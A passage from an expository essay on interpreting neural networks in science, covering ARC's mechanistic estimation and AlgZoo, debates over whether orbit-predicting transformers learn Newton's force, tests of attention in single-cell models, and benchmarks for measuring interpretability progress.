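| w₁ and w₂ are positive | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits |
| All three weights are positive | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

An explanation that merely listed the eight answers would also cost 8 bits, so restating the behaviour gains nothing.

ARC also uses the total to define full understanding: an explanation qualifies if its total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Training the toy network meant choosing one of 2³ = 8 possible weight settings, which takes 3 bits. The last explanation in the table totals 3 bits, so it meets the standard. A higher total would mean that the explanation relied on coincidences that training did not have to arrange, which would suggest that a better explanation exists.

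The standard is harder to apply to a real network, because no one knows exactly how many bits of optimisation its training involved. The storage size of the weights gives an upper limit, but the true number may be far lower.

### Comparing with sampling

Estimating a network's accuracy by sampling requires no understanding. One runs it on N random inputs and counts the right answers. If the true accuracy is q, the standard error of the result is

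√(q(1 − q)/N)

If a model is 95% accurate, measuring that accuracy by sampling with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points requires N = 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.001² = 47,500 samples. Ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many samples. By this measure, a mechanistic estimate is worth having only if it is as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. An estimate that is typically wrong by 2 percentage points is no better than running the model on about 120 random inputs.

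Knowing the structure helps most with rare events. In an example from ARC, a network fails only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million runs, and multiplying them gives a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the failure directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given a suitable explanation roughly no larger than the network. The first version had a loophole, because the explanation could just contain the answer. To address this, ARC requires good estimates for a question chosen at random from many about the network. For the hairpin account, this could mean estimating how often ESMFold predicts a hairpin in randomly chosen groups of proteins, as well as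 overall.

*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an introduction for general readers, describes the proposal as a valuable attempt to give mechanistic interpretability a clear goal. Anyone can check whether an estimate beats sampling. However, some other methods that ignore a network's internals work better than plain random sampling. According to *Low probability estimation*, which summarises a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, his team tested ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals beat plain sampling but did worse than more sophisticated sampling methods.

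### AlgZoo

AlgZoo is a collection of networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, that ARC released as test cases for full understanding. ARC has studied one family in the most detail, recurrent networks whose task is to give the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read the sequence one number at a time and update a small set of neurons after each number.

The smallest network ARC describes has 10 weights and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to pick the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. It makes its choice according to the sign of Δ, the difference between its two output scores. Because the network uses ReLU and adds no constants, the plane of possible inputs divides into wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge,

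Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive coefficients that depend on the weights. In four wedges, the network is right because the appropriate coefficient is the larger one. In two others, it is right only to the extent that the coefficients are equal, and they are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which closely matches the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well.

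The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

| Fact that the explanation relies on | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of 4 weights is above or below 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 bits |
| Near equality of the coefficients in two wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 bits |
| Accuracy still unexplained | About 0 bits |

ARC thinks training plausibly needed about 40 bits of optimisation, since it probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, so ARC is fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding. The calculation of the 40 bits is convincing, but it has to match the amount of optimisation training needed, and that amount is a judgement. If each weight took up 32 bits, the upper limit would be 320 bits, which is too loose to settle the question.

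The analysis also led to a better network. ARC set all the weights to +1 or −1 by hand, following the pattern the explanation suggested, and the resulting network was right every time.

The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. Checking each region separately would be too clumsy, so ARC used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. Its estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, and a hand-built network reached 99.99% accuracy. ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smaller one.

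The same approach fails on a network with 432 weights and 16 neurons that takes sequences of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation, so ARC looked for features instead. One neuron approximately holds the largest number before the latest one. A second holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Three more neurons combine these signals, and some of them track what the maximum would be without one particular earlier number.

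ARC extended this idea to build a 22-neuron network that reached 99%, but that network does not explain the original. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that do not fit the pattern, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its design. It had also ignored the approximation errors, which matter more in the more complicated neurons. The explanation is incomplete because it does not yield an adequate estimate of the 95.3%. ARC challenged other researchers to find a method that matches sampling on this network. To prevent lucky guesses, it suggested testing the method on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights.

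Several readers attempted the challenge. One used the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and the time since the largest appeared, to describe the activity of four neurons with an R² of 0.992, but had not yet examined most of the other neurons. Another found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduced the network's accuracy, and that the network works differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Both made real progress, but they based much of their description on watching the network run, and a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce the same patterns from the weights. By late September 2026, ARC had not announced a solution.

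### Progress on untrained networks

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) describes a method for estimating the average output of a random-weight MLP without running it. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates means, variances and more complex statistics for each layer from those of the previous one.

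For a given number of layers and precision, sampling takes time proportional to n², where n is the number of neurons per layer. ARC's method takes time proportional to n, so it is faster if the layers are wide enough. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's error using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, but it often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised it for the hardware. It also estimated some rare-event probabilities to within 30% when they were 100 times too small for a comparable sample to detect.

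The method relies on the weights being random. In a trained network, specific higher-order patterns can matter much more, and the calculation would have to include them. ARC therefore describes the result as a "base case", and hopes to update an explanation step by step as training changes the weights. The method also breaks down as the number of layers grows, and ARC has started a contest with the company AIcrowd to improve it. The contest uses only random networks, so a winning entry would not show how to explain learned behaviour.

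### Limits of estimates as explanations

A mechanistic estimate doesn't have to be understandable to people. ARC expects the explanation of a large network to be a formal object that an algorithm reads, possibly as large and as hard to follow as the network. It describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". A biologist who asks how ESMFold chooses between hairpins and helices would learn little from such an object, even if it predicted the model's accuracy perfectly. In Craver's terms, the object might be complete but would not satisfy the request for an explanation.

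The two aims can still support each other. People can follow ARC's account of the 10-weight network, and the estimate confirms that the account omits nothing important for the network's accuracy. For a larger model, a team could write an account that people can follow and use an estimate to check it for gaps.

A correct average can also hide mistakes that cancel out, as in causal scrubbing. If an account of ESMFold predicts too many hairpins in one group of proteins and too few in another, its overall estimate may still be right. ARC's requirement to answer many questions would help expose these mistakes, unless they also cancel out within each group.

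A good estimate of the loss, like a high loss-recovered score, may miss a mechanism that matters for only a few proteins. A team interested in one rare fold would need to make that fold the target of the estimate.

ARC also hopes to detect individual cases in which a network gives a good answer for the wrong reasons. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that no one has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the work is mostly on hold. The researcher also acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

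That rule needs an exception for scientific data. No one can deduce from a network's weights which proteins exist, so that information has to come from samples. The post allows sampling for the data as long as the analysis of the network remains mechanistic. It also says ARC has spent very little time on this problem, although the problem matters more for protein and genome models than for networks that sort random numbers.

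Nobody knows how much work it would take to explain a large model. The small version of ESM-2 has about 250,000 times as many weights as the largest AlgoZoo network that ARC believes it more or less understands, and Evo 2 has more than a billion times as many. ARC hopes to find explanations automatically during training, using no more than about as much compute as the training itself. *Returning to ARC* (2026), a post by ARC's new executive director, calls this a bet. The director considers it very likely that good explanations exist for all such model behaviour, but thinks it less than 50% likely that finding them is practical.

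## Whether the model's mechanism is also nature's

Even a full explanation of ESM-2 or Evo 2 might not explain proteins or genomes. Training rewards a network for matching the results of a natural process, and the network can often do that through steps that have no counterpart in nature.

### Two models with the same answers

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make this argument in general terms. Scientists who interpret a model usually have two kinds of evidence. The model's predictions match what happens in nature (reliability), and the explanation matches the model (faithfulness). Oh and Jin write this as a chain,

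f ← h* ← g*

where f is the process in nature, h* is the model that approximates it, and g* is the explanation that approximates the model. Researchers measure reliability by comparing the model's outputs with nature's outcomes, and they measure faithfulness from the model alone. Neither measurement uses any information about how nature produces its outcomes.

Imagine two models that predict perfectly for every possible input, only one of which goes through the same steps as nature. A researcher could explain either model with perfect faithfulness, but only one of the explanations would be true of nature. Because the scores would be identical, a scientist who had just one of these models could not tell from them which one it was.

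Real models fall short of this in ways that are sometimes easier to detect. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They mapped the image regions that most affected the output and found that the networks relied partly on the markers that label left and right. Swapping such a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the explanation was faithful. But the markers were useful only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

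Testing at new hospitals would not expose a shortcut that works in every hospital. Oh and Jin's example is how patients are positioned for the X-ray. If radiographers everywhere position sick patients differently, a network that detects position and one that detects disease will make the same predictions on all the available images, however many there are. To tell the networks apart, someone has to find a ward where every patient lies the same way, or edit the images so that position no longer matches disease. Both require knowledge of patients that the two scores don't provide.

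The argument is convincing for models trained on observations but weaker for a model that also predicts the results of experiments. Oh and Jin use "structure" to mean a phenomenon's causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. A model that correctly predicted what happens when biologists silence any combination of genes would have much of the counterfactual organisation right, whatever its internal steps. Most of the models in earlier sections learned from proteins, genomes and cells as they occur, so their accuracy is much weaker evidence that they have the causes right.

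### A network that predicts orbits

Planetary motion is a good test case because astronomers learned to predict it before they could explain it. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses in the early seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a gravitational force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn the force behind them.

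They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen.

Vafa and colleagues then tested the network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another when the data leave several options open. According to Newton, a planet's future depends only on the present state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that had learned this should also rely on the state when it learns a new task. The test has six steps:

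1. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset, the output is a different weighted sum of the numbers that make up the state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means continuing its training on the new task.
3. Have all 100 copies predict the outputs for the same set of new orbits.
4. For every pair of orbits, calculate how similar the copies' predictions are.
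5. Repeat this with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.
6. Check whether the pairs that the oracle treats as similar are also the pairs that the network treats as similar.

In the orbit experiment, the similarity of orbits i and j is

I(i, j) = −(1/100) Σ [m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ)]²

where m_D is the copy trained on dataset D and the sum runs over all 100 datasets. The value is 0 if every copy gives the two orbits the same output, and negative otherwise. The network did poorly. It often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state.

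The researchers also tested the force directly. They fine-tuned the network on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the remaining forces badly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The table shows the results for five samples of solar systems. In the formulas, r is the distance between the planet and the star, and m₁ and m₂ are their masses, respectively.

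| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the formulas do not even contain the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from every sample when applied to an oracle trained on the true state.

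The table supports the claim that the fine-tuned network's predictions do not follow a single law. It does not show that the network contains five strange laws of gravity, because symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, even very noisy ones.

Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what such networks learn instead by studying networks trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned these networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the reconstructed boards often contained mistakes but still allowed the same legal next moves as the real ones. To predict the next move, the networks had needed only enough of the board to tell which moves were legal.

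### Did the network lack the force, or lose it?

Two replies from 2026 dispute the explanation for the orbit result. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning destroyed what the network had learned. They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's estimates of the force correlated at 0.91 with the true values. A probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, and the fully fine-tuned network reached 0.05.

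They also found a likely cause. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, so fine-tuning did little to preserve what the network had learned about orbits in general. Afterward, its activations contained less information about speed and distance but retained the information about mass.

Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have had knowledge that it lacked. On simulations of a supernova, which all the networks predicted badly, the probe's estimates of the energy were off by 140% on average. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the error to 18%, apparently because the network learned the task from scratch. A network's score after fine-tuning, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of whether it had the knowledge beforehand.

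However, the probe did not recover Newton's law exactly. Its force estimates were off by about 25% on average, and the formula fitted to them was 1/r² plus a leftover term that depends on the distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r².

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the original network's design. Dividing the coordinates into 7,000 bins hides which bins are close together, so the network has to learn this from the data. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe could read the coordinates from the bins' representations with an R² of only 0.86. In the probe's output, a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

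Liu and colleagues instead trained networks on continuous coordinates, with noise added to the earlier positions so that small errors would not build up. They also varied the number of earlier positions that the network could see. Newton's laws require only two, as a standard approximation for small time steps shows:

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only two positions needs something like the acceleration, which is proportional to the force, to predict the next one, while a network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. The probe results suggest that the networks did this.

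| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions also made better long-range predictions, so choosing the most accurate network would have led away from Newton's theory. A complete explanation of this network might describe how it fits ellipses without mentioning a force. It would be true of the network and the shape of the orbits, but it wouldn't explain why planets follow them.

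Liu and colleagues knew that two positions were enough because they already knew the physics. Oh and Jin discuss this kind of case, in which researchers restrict a model so that it has to share some of nature's structure. A faithful explanation of the model can then describe that structure, but the researchers put it there. A biologist who doesn't know how a cell works doesn't know which restriction to impose.

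Both replies rely on probes, so neither shows that the network uses the force. A more direct test would be to change the force inside the network and check whether the predicted path bends by the right amount.

### Genes that change together

Cell biology has no equivalent of Newton's law to compare a model with, but biologists can silence a gene and see which others respond. These experiments can test a popular way of reading models such as Geneformer and scGPT, in which researchers treat strong attention to gene A when the model processes gene B as a sign that A regulates B.

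The sign may be misleading because the expression levels of two genes can rise and fall together without either gene affecting the other. If gene C switches on both A and B, a model can use A to predict B, but silencing A leaves B unchanged. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested attention against experiments that silence genes.

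The main data came from an experiment that reduced the activity of 2,024 genes, one per cell, in over 640,000 cells of a human line called K562. For each of 280 targeted genes, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by Geneformer's attention and checked whether the genes that changed were near the top. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen gene that changed ranks above one that did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kendiukhov chose layer 13 for the main test in advance, using separate data from brain tissue.

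| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention, layer 13 | 0.704 |
| Simple correlation between the genes' expression | 0.703 |
| How much each gene's expression varies between cells | 0.881 |

Attention did no better than correlation, and both did much worse than variability. That last result is damaging because the variability ranking is the same whichever gene the experimenters silence, so it cannot contain any information about which gene regulates which. It probably scores well because some genes respond to many kinds of disturbance, or because changes in them are easier to detect.

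Kendiukhov then tested whether attention improved predictions based on such simple properties. A regression on each gene's average expression, its variability and the share of cells in which it goes undetected scored 0.895. Adding attention lowered the score by 0.0004. The test used almost 560,000 pairs of genes, so it could have detected a contribution much too small for most biologists to care about.

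Attention did score higher than correlation in cells from the retina (0.747 compared with 0.658), but variability alone scored 0.866, and adding attention to the regression raised the regression's score of 0.942 by only 0.0001. Attention was apparently a better stand-in than correlation for the simple properties in these cells. In another K562 experiment, which increased the activity of genes, attention scored lower than correlation (0.55 compared with 0.65).

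The study's ablation results are less convincing. Removing the 50 attention heads that best matched a database of known regulatory links lowered the score only from 0.704 to 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it slightly more, to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the supposedly regulatory heads have no special causal importance. But the starting score of 0.704 came from layer 13. If the scores after each removal also came from layer 13's attention, removing parts of the model that operate after that attention step could not have changed them. That would explain why removing every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left the score at exactly 0.704.

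Another limitation, which Kendiukhov acknowledges, is the lack of a positive control. No method known to find true regulatory links passed the same test, so the test might be unable to detect them. Silencing a gene also affects many others indirectly, so a list of all the genes that changed will include many that are not its direct targets.

Attention is only one part of the model, and regulatory knowledge could be elsewhere. Kendiukhov's circuit maps, described in *Testing a whole proposed mechanism*, are built from features rather than attention. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) looked for regulatory knowledge in the features of Geneformer and scGPT. Between 29% and 59% of the features matched a biological annotation, but their responses to silenced genes were rarely specific (6.2%). The paper concludes that the models encode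 co-expression and biological pathways rather than causal regulation.

This fits the way the models learn. They predict gene expression in mostly unperturbed cells, and co-expression is enough for that. An excellent explanation of Geneformer could therefore describe only which genes are expressed together. The sparse autoencoder paper suggests training on perturbation data as a remedy, because the model would then have to predict the relevant causal differences.

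### Separating the laboratory from the cell

A model can also learn the biases of the experimental method that produced its data. In cells, DNA winds around groups of proteins to form nucleosomes, whose positions affect which genes the cell can use. Biologists map nucleosomes by digesting the DNA between them with an enzyme called MNase and sequencing what remains. But MNase cuts some sequences more readily than others. A network that predicts the results from the DNA sequence will learn this cutting bias along with the sequence patterns that influence where nucleosomes form, and a faithful explanation of the network will include both.

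*Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, published in *Nature Communications* in August 2026, introduces PISA, a method that helps separate them. The networks it explains predict a profile, with one value for each position along a stretch of DNA. Many attribution methods reduce this profile to a single number before calculating how much each DNA letter contributed to it. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) points out that the choice of how to reduce the profile can strongly affect the result. PISA avoids this choice by explaining one position of the profile at a time.

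According to its documentation, BPReveal, the software that runs PISA, calculates how much each letter of the input contributes to the output at one position. The contributions are based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it. They are in natural logarithms, so a letter with a contribution of 0.69 roughly doubles the predicted signal at that position (e^0.69 ≈ 2). Repeating the calculation for every position produces a grid that shows which letters affect the predicted signal, and where.

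The grid helps because a protein's binding site and the enzyme's bias can have different spatial patterns. A preference for cutting a certain sequence should show up close to the cut, while a sequence that positions a nucleosome can affect the signal further away. The researchers also used the symmetry between the two ends of a nucleosome to estimate the enzyme's bias. After accounting for this bias, they trained networks focused on nucleosomes and used them to find sequence patterns that position nucleosomes and to study the boundaries between larger regions of folded DNA.

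Outside knowledge closed part of the gap here. The network did not label any pattern as an artefact, but the researchers could tell which ones were because they knew how the enzyme works and what a nucleosome looks like. They can remove only the biases they know about, though, so a bias in another step of the experiment might remain.

They also used the networks to design DNA sequences with altered nucleosome arrangements. Biologists can test these predicted arrangements by putting the sequences into living cells and mapping the nucleosomes, preferably with a method that doesn't depend on MNase. *A clearer view of what AI learns from DNA* (2026), a press release from the Stowers Institute, where the laboratory is based, also presents PISA as a guide to new experiments.

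### Knowledge taken out of a model

Some researchers go further and claim to have extracted biological knowledge from a model. Such a claim is easier to trust if it holds without the model, holds for new data, and passes an experiment whose prediction and analysis the researchers fixed beforehand.

*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports that scGPT arranges blood cells on a map with about 8 to 10 dimensions, whose branches correspond to the developmental paths from stem cells to mature types. To turn the map into a separate algorithm, the researchers copied a fixed operation from scGPT's attention weights, trained a small adaptor to go with it, and added an output stage for each task.

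The algorithm runs without the rest of scGPT, although it still contains some of the model's weights. It is harder to say how much of its success comes from those weights, since the adaptor and the output stage also involve learning. Replacing the copied operation with a random one and retraining the other parts would help answer this.

The evidence from new data is stronger. The researchers validated the map on 564,253 cells from a collection that did not overlap with the data used to find it. They then applied the algorithm, without retraining it, to immune cells from several other donors. Its trustworthiness score was 0.993, where 1 means that neighbouring cells on the map are also neighbours in the original data. Shuffled data rarely scored as high (p = 0.0005), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

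It is less clear what the map shows about development. Four components account for 66.2% of the damage done by ablation, and they correspond to the genes of B cells, granulocytes, monocytes, and T cells and their relatives. Biologists already knew these groups, so finding them is reassuring but not a discovery. A map built from recorded cells shows which states resemble each other, but not what makes a stem cell take one branch instead of another. To test whether the algorithm captures that cause, biologists could use it to pick a gene whose silencing should divert cells from one branch to another, publish the prediction, and then silence the gene in stem cells.

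Goodfire and Prima Mente examined a model and identified the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood as a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease, a claim with more direct medical use. Both companies would profit if it is right, so confirmation from an independent group matters more than usual.

Laboratories can measure fragment length without any model, so an independent group could test the claim directly. The group could fix a simple rule based on length alone, apply it to patients from clinics not involved in the original work, and see how well it identifies those with the disease. It would also need to check that the clinics handled every blood sample the same way. Otherwise, fragment length might reveal where a sample came from, as the markers on the X-rays did. A successful test would establish a useful biomarker, but it would not explain how Alzheimer's disease changes the fragments.

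### What an opaque model can teach us

Philosophers disagree about how much science we can learn from models like these. Juan Durán has defended a reliabilist view, on which a sufficiently reliable model can justify belief in its results even if no one understands how it works. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions but not for claims about mechanisms.

Emily Sullivan defends a more ambitious role for opaque models. She compares them to the idealised models that scientists have long used, which leave out or distort much of reality but still help us understand it. In her view, a machine learning model doesn't have to resemble its subject to be useful, but scientists need evidence linking the two before the model can suggest how a phenomenon might work. Catherine Elgin's idea that a representation can be "true enough" for its purpose supports a similar defence, that an approximation can teach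 us about the world as long as we know its limits.

The orbit networks show why this defence is appealing. Kepler's ellipses accurately describe the motion of a single planet around its star, so an explanation of the 100-position network could lead someone to a true statement about planets. That statement has limits, because other planets pull an orbit away from a perfect ellipse. Neither the network's accuracy on isolated planets nor a faithful account of its workings would reveal those limits, so astronomers would have to find them by observing real planets.

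Oh and Jin therefore agree with Sullivan that interpretation can produce hypotheses, but insist that a hypothesis needs some outside support before it deserves attention. Without that support, we can't tell the features that matter in nature from accidents of the training data. This requirement seems right for a clinical trial, but I think it is too strict for hypotheses that are easy to test. A laboratory that can silence a thousand genes at once loses little by including ten that a model suggested for no known reason.

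Oh and Jin point out that a model and its subject can share a structure at one level and differ below it. For example, the formation of a hairpin might depend on the charges of its two strands in both ESMFold and a real protein, even though ESMFold adds up lists of numbers and the protein moves through water. A claim about nature should therefore specify which step the two are supposed to share.

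If the hairpin team wanted to claim that attraction between opposite charges also helps real hairpins form, comparing more of ESMFold's predictions with real structures would only test the model's reliability again. A better experiment would vary something that ESMFold never receives, such as the amount of salt in the water, since salt weakens the attraction between charges. The team could choose 20 short proteins that form hairpins, half with opposite charges on their strands and half without, and predict in writing that added salt will destabilise the first group more. If it does, the measurements would support the claim about charge independently of ESMFold. They would not show that real strands respond to charge first and settle their distance later, because testing that would require observing the proteins as they fold.

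## Measuring progress across a project

The hairpin project could take a team several years, from the first probe to the salt experiment. During that time, the people who fund or review it will want to know whether it is getting closer to a full explanation, and they can't judge that from a growing list of publications.

### Six levels of result

In August 2026, Kendiukhov, who ran the tests of attention in Geneformer, listed six levels of results for research that interprets biological models. The hairpin examples are illustrative.

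| Level | Result | Hairpin example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers can decode a biological property from the model | A probe on ESMFold's activations finds the amino acids in hairpins |
| 2 | A feature has a coherent biological meaning | A feature fires at tight turns |
| 3 | The feature adds information beyond simple baselines and known confounders | It predicts hairpins better than the letters of the turn do |
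| 4 | Changing the feature changes the model's computation | Removing it makes predicted hairpins disappear |
| 5 | The result carries over to other data, models or species, or becomes a tool of its own | The same feature works in OpenFold |
| 6 | It predicts an unknown biological fact, and an experiment planned in advance confirms it | It points to an unsuspected hairpin, which a laboratory then finds |

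Kendiukhov orders the levels by how exciting the result is and thinks most of the difficult work begins between levels 3 and 5. The list is useful for checking a single claim. For example, attention in Geneformer failed at level 3 because it added nothing beyond simple properties of the genes.

The order of the levels does not measure how much of a network researchers have explained. If the length of DNA fragments in the blood proves to be a sign of Alzheimer's disease in new patients, that will be a level 6 result even if nobody learns how the model used it. ARC's account of its 10-weight network explains almost everything about the network's accuracy, but it can never reach level 6 because the network only compares random numbers. A team could reach level 4 with fifty separate features without knowing how they work together. A funder should therefore ask about each level separately and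 use other measures to judge how close the project is to a full explanation.

### Five yardsticks

The count of named features is the easiest number to report and to raise. A larger dictionary contains more features, and a language model can name them all, as GPT-5 did for the 16,384 features of ESMC. A broad feature may also split into several narrow ones in a larger dictionary, which raises the count without adding knowledge. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Leo Gao, 2025) describes a stricter test. Researchers write down when each feature fires, replace the model's activations with values simulated from these descriptions, and check whether the model still performs as well.

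A team can raise the share of behaviour that a circuit reproduces just by adding parts, since the whole network reproduces all of it. Even among circuits of the same size, a higher faithfulness score may not mean a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found in language models by automatic search methods. The researchers measured faithfulness by comparing each circuit's output probabilities with the model's. They then ran the circuits on new prompts and, for most tasks, counted how often each gave the model's answer. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

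A faithfulness score can mislead, partly because the parts outside the circuit take replacement values, which give the parts inside it unusual inputs. A circuit can score well just because it happens to handle those inputs. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals, the ranking reversed in 96 of 100 cases they had selected. Their second measure is imperfect too, because it also uses replacement values and mostly leaves out how confident the circuit is. But a project shouldn't count a small gain in faithfulness as progress when two reasonable measures disagree this often.

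The share of components with a known role is closer to what a full explanation requires, but it depends on what counts as a role. Someone could assign "processes structural information" to all 48 blocks of ESMFold's trunk and report 100%. The share can mislead even when the roles are precise. ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons (31%) in its 432-weight network do, but this did not give it an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

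Predicting the results of interventions that nobody has yet run is the hardest of these measures to inflate, because the team has to commit to an answer and a wrong account will usually lead to some wrong predictions. But the team should compare its score with that of always predicting "no change", which may already be high. A team might also predict very well without understanding ESMFold any better, by training a second network on the results of 10,000 earlier interventions. To guard against this, outsiders should choose the interventions and include kinds that the team has not tried, such as removing three features at once when all earlier tests removed one.

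Kendiukhov also proposes measuring the scientific return, meaning whether interpretability produces better hypotheses than cheaper methods for the same computing, staff time and laboratory money. One cheaper method is comparing gene activity in healthy and diseased cells. A laboratory could test 50 genes suggested by a model's features and 50 suggested by the cheaper method, without telling the experimenters which are which. If 12 of the first group and 8 of the second turn out to matter, the difference could easily be chance, so the comparison would need more genes or several rounds. This measure is the most relevant one for a funder who wants new biology, but it can rise for reasons unrelated to understanding, such as a better model or better laboratory equipment.

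### Networks with known answers

Researchers can test whether a method recovers mechanisms by trying it on a network whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know where each step happens. These networks look quite unlike trained ones. InterpBench (2024) is a collection of small transformers that are more realistic because they are trained, and each carries out a given algorithm in known places.

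Researchers can also use such networks to find flawed metrics. Geng and colleagues replaced some parts of the known circuits in ten InterpBench networks with parts from outside those circuits, then compared the altered circuits with the originals. In one network, when everything outside the circuit was set to zero, the faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 71.7% of comparisons. In those cases, the higher-ranked circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit did.

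Most benchmarks test only whether a method can locate a circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that few test whether anyone can explain what the circuit's parts do, and proposes one that does, based on InterpBench. This benchmark comes closer to testing explanation.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of methods. It has two tracks. The circuit track tests how well a method finds the components and connections behind a behaviour. The variable track tests how well a method finds where a network stores a particular quantity, and scores the method using interchange interventions. The four main tasks are arithmetic, choosing between names, multiple-choice questions about coloured objects,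 and school science questions. The benchmark uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and one small network trained to contain a known circuit for the names task.

The circuit track uses the faithfulness ratio f, which is 0 for the fully ablated model and 1 for the intact one. For each method, Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and use these values to approximate two areas:

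CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD) both score a method's circuits across a range of sizes, from keeping none of the model's connections to keeping all of them. CPR is higher when the circuits do the task better, while CMD measures how much they differ from the model, so 0 is best. Suppose one method's circuits match the model exactly at every size, and another's favour the right answer 1.5 times as strongly as the model does. The first method gets a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0, and the second gets 1.5 and 0.5. The second scores higher on CPR although its circuits are less like the model, so CMD is the better guide for anyone who wants an explanation.

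The method that did best on average on the circuit track estimated each connection's importance from the network's gradients, which is much faster than replacing connections one at a time. But the table shows that the methods that best reproduced GPT-2's behaviour on the names task were not always good at finding the known circuit. Recovery is the probability that a connection in the known circuit ranks above one outside it.

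| Method | CMD for GPT-2 (0 is best) | Recovery of the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
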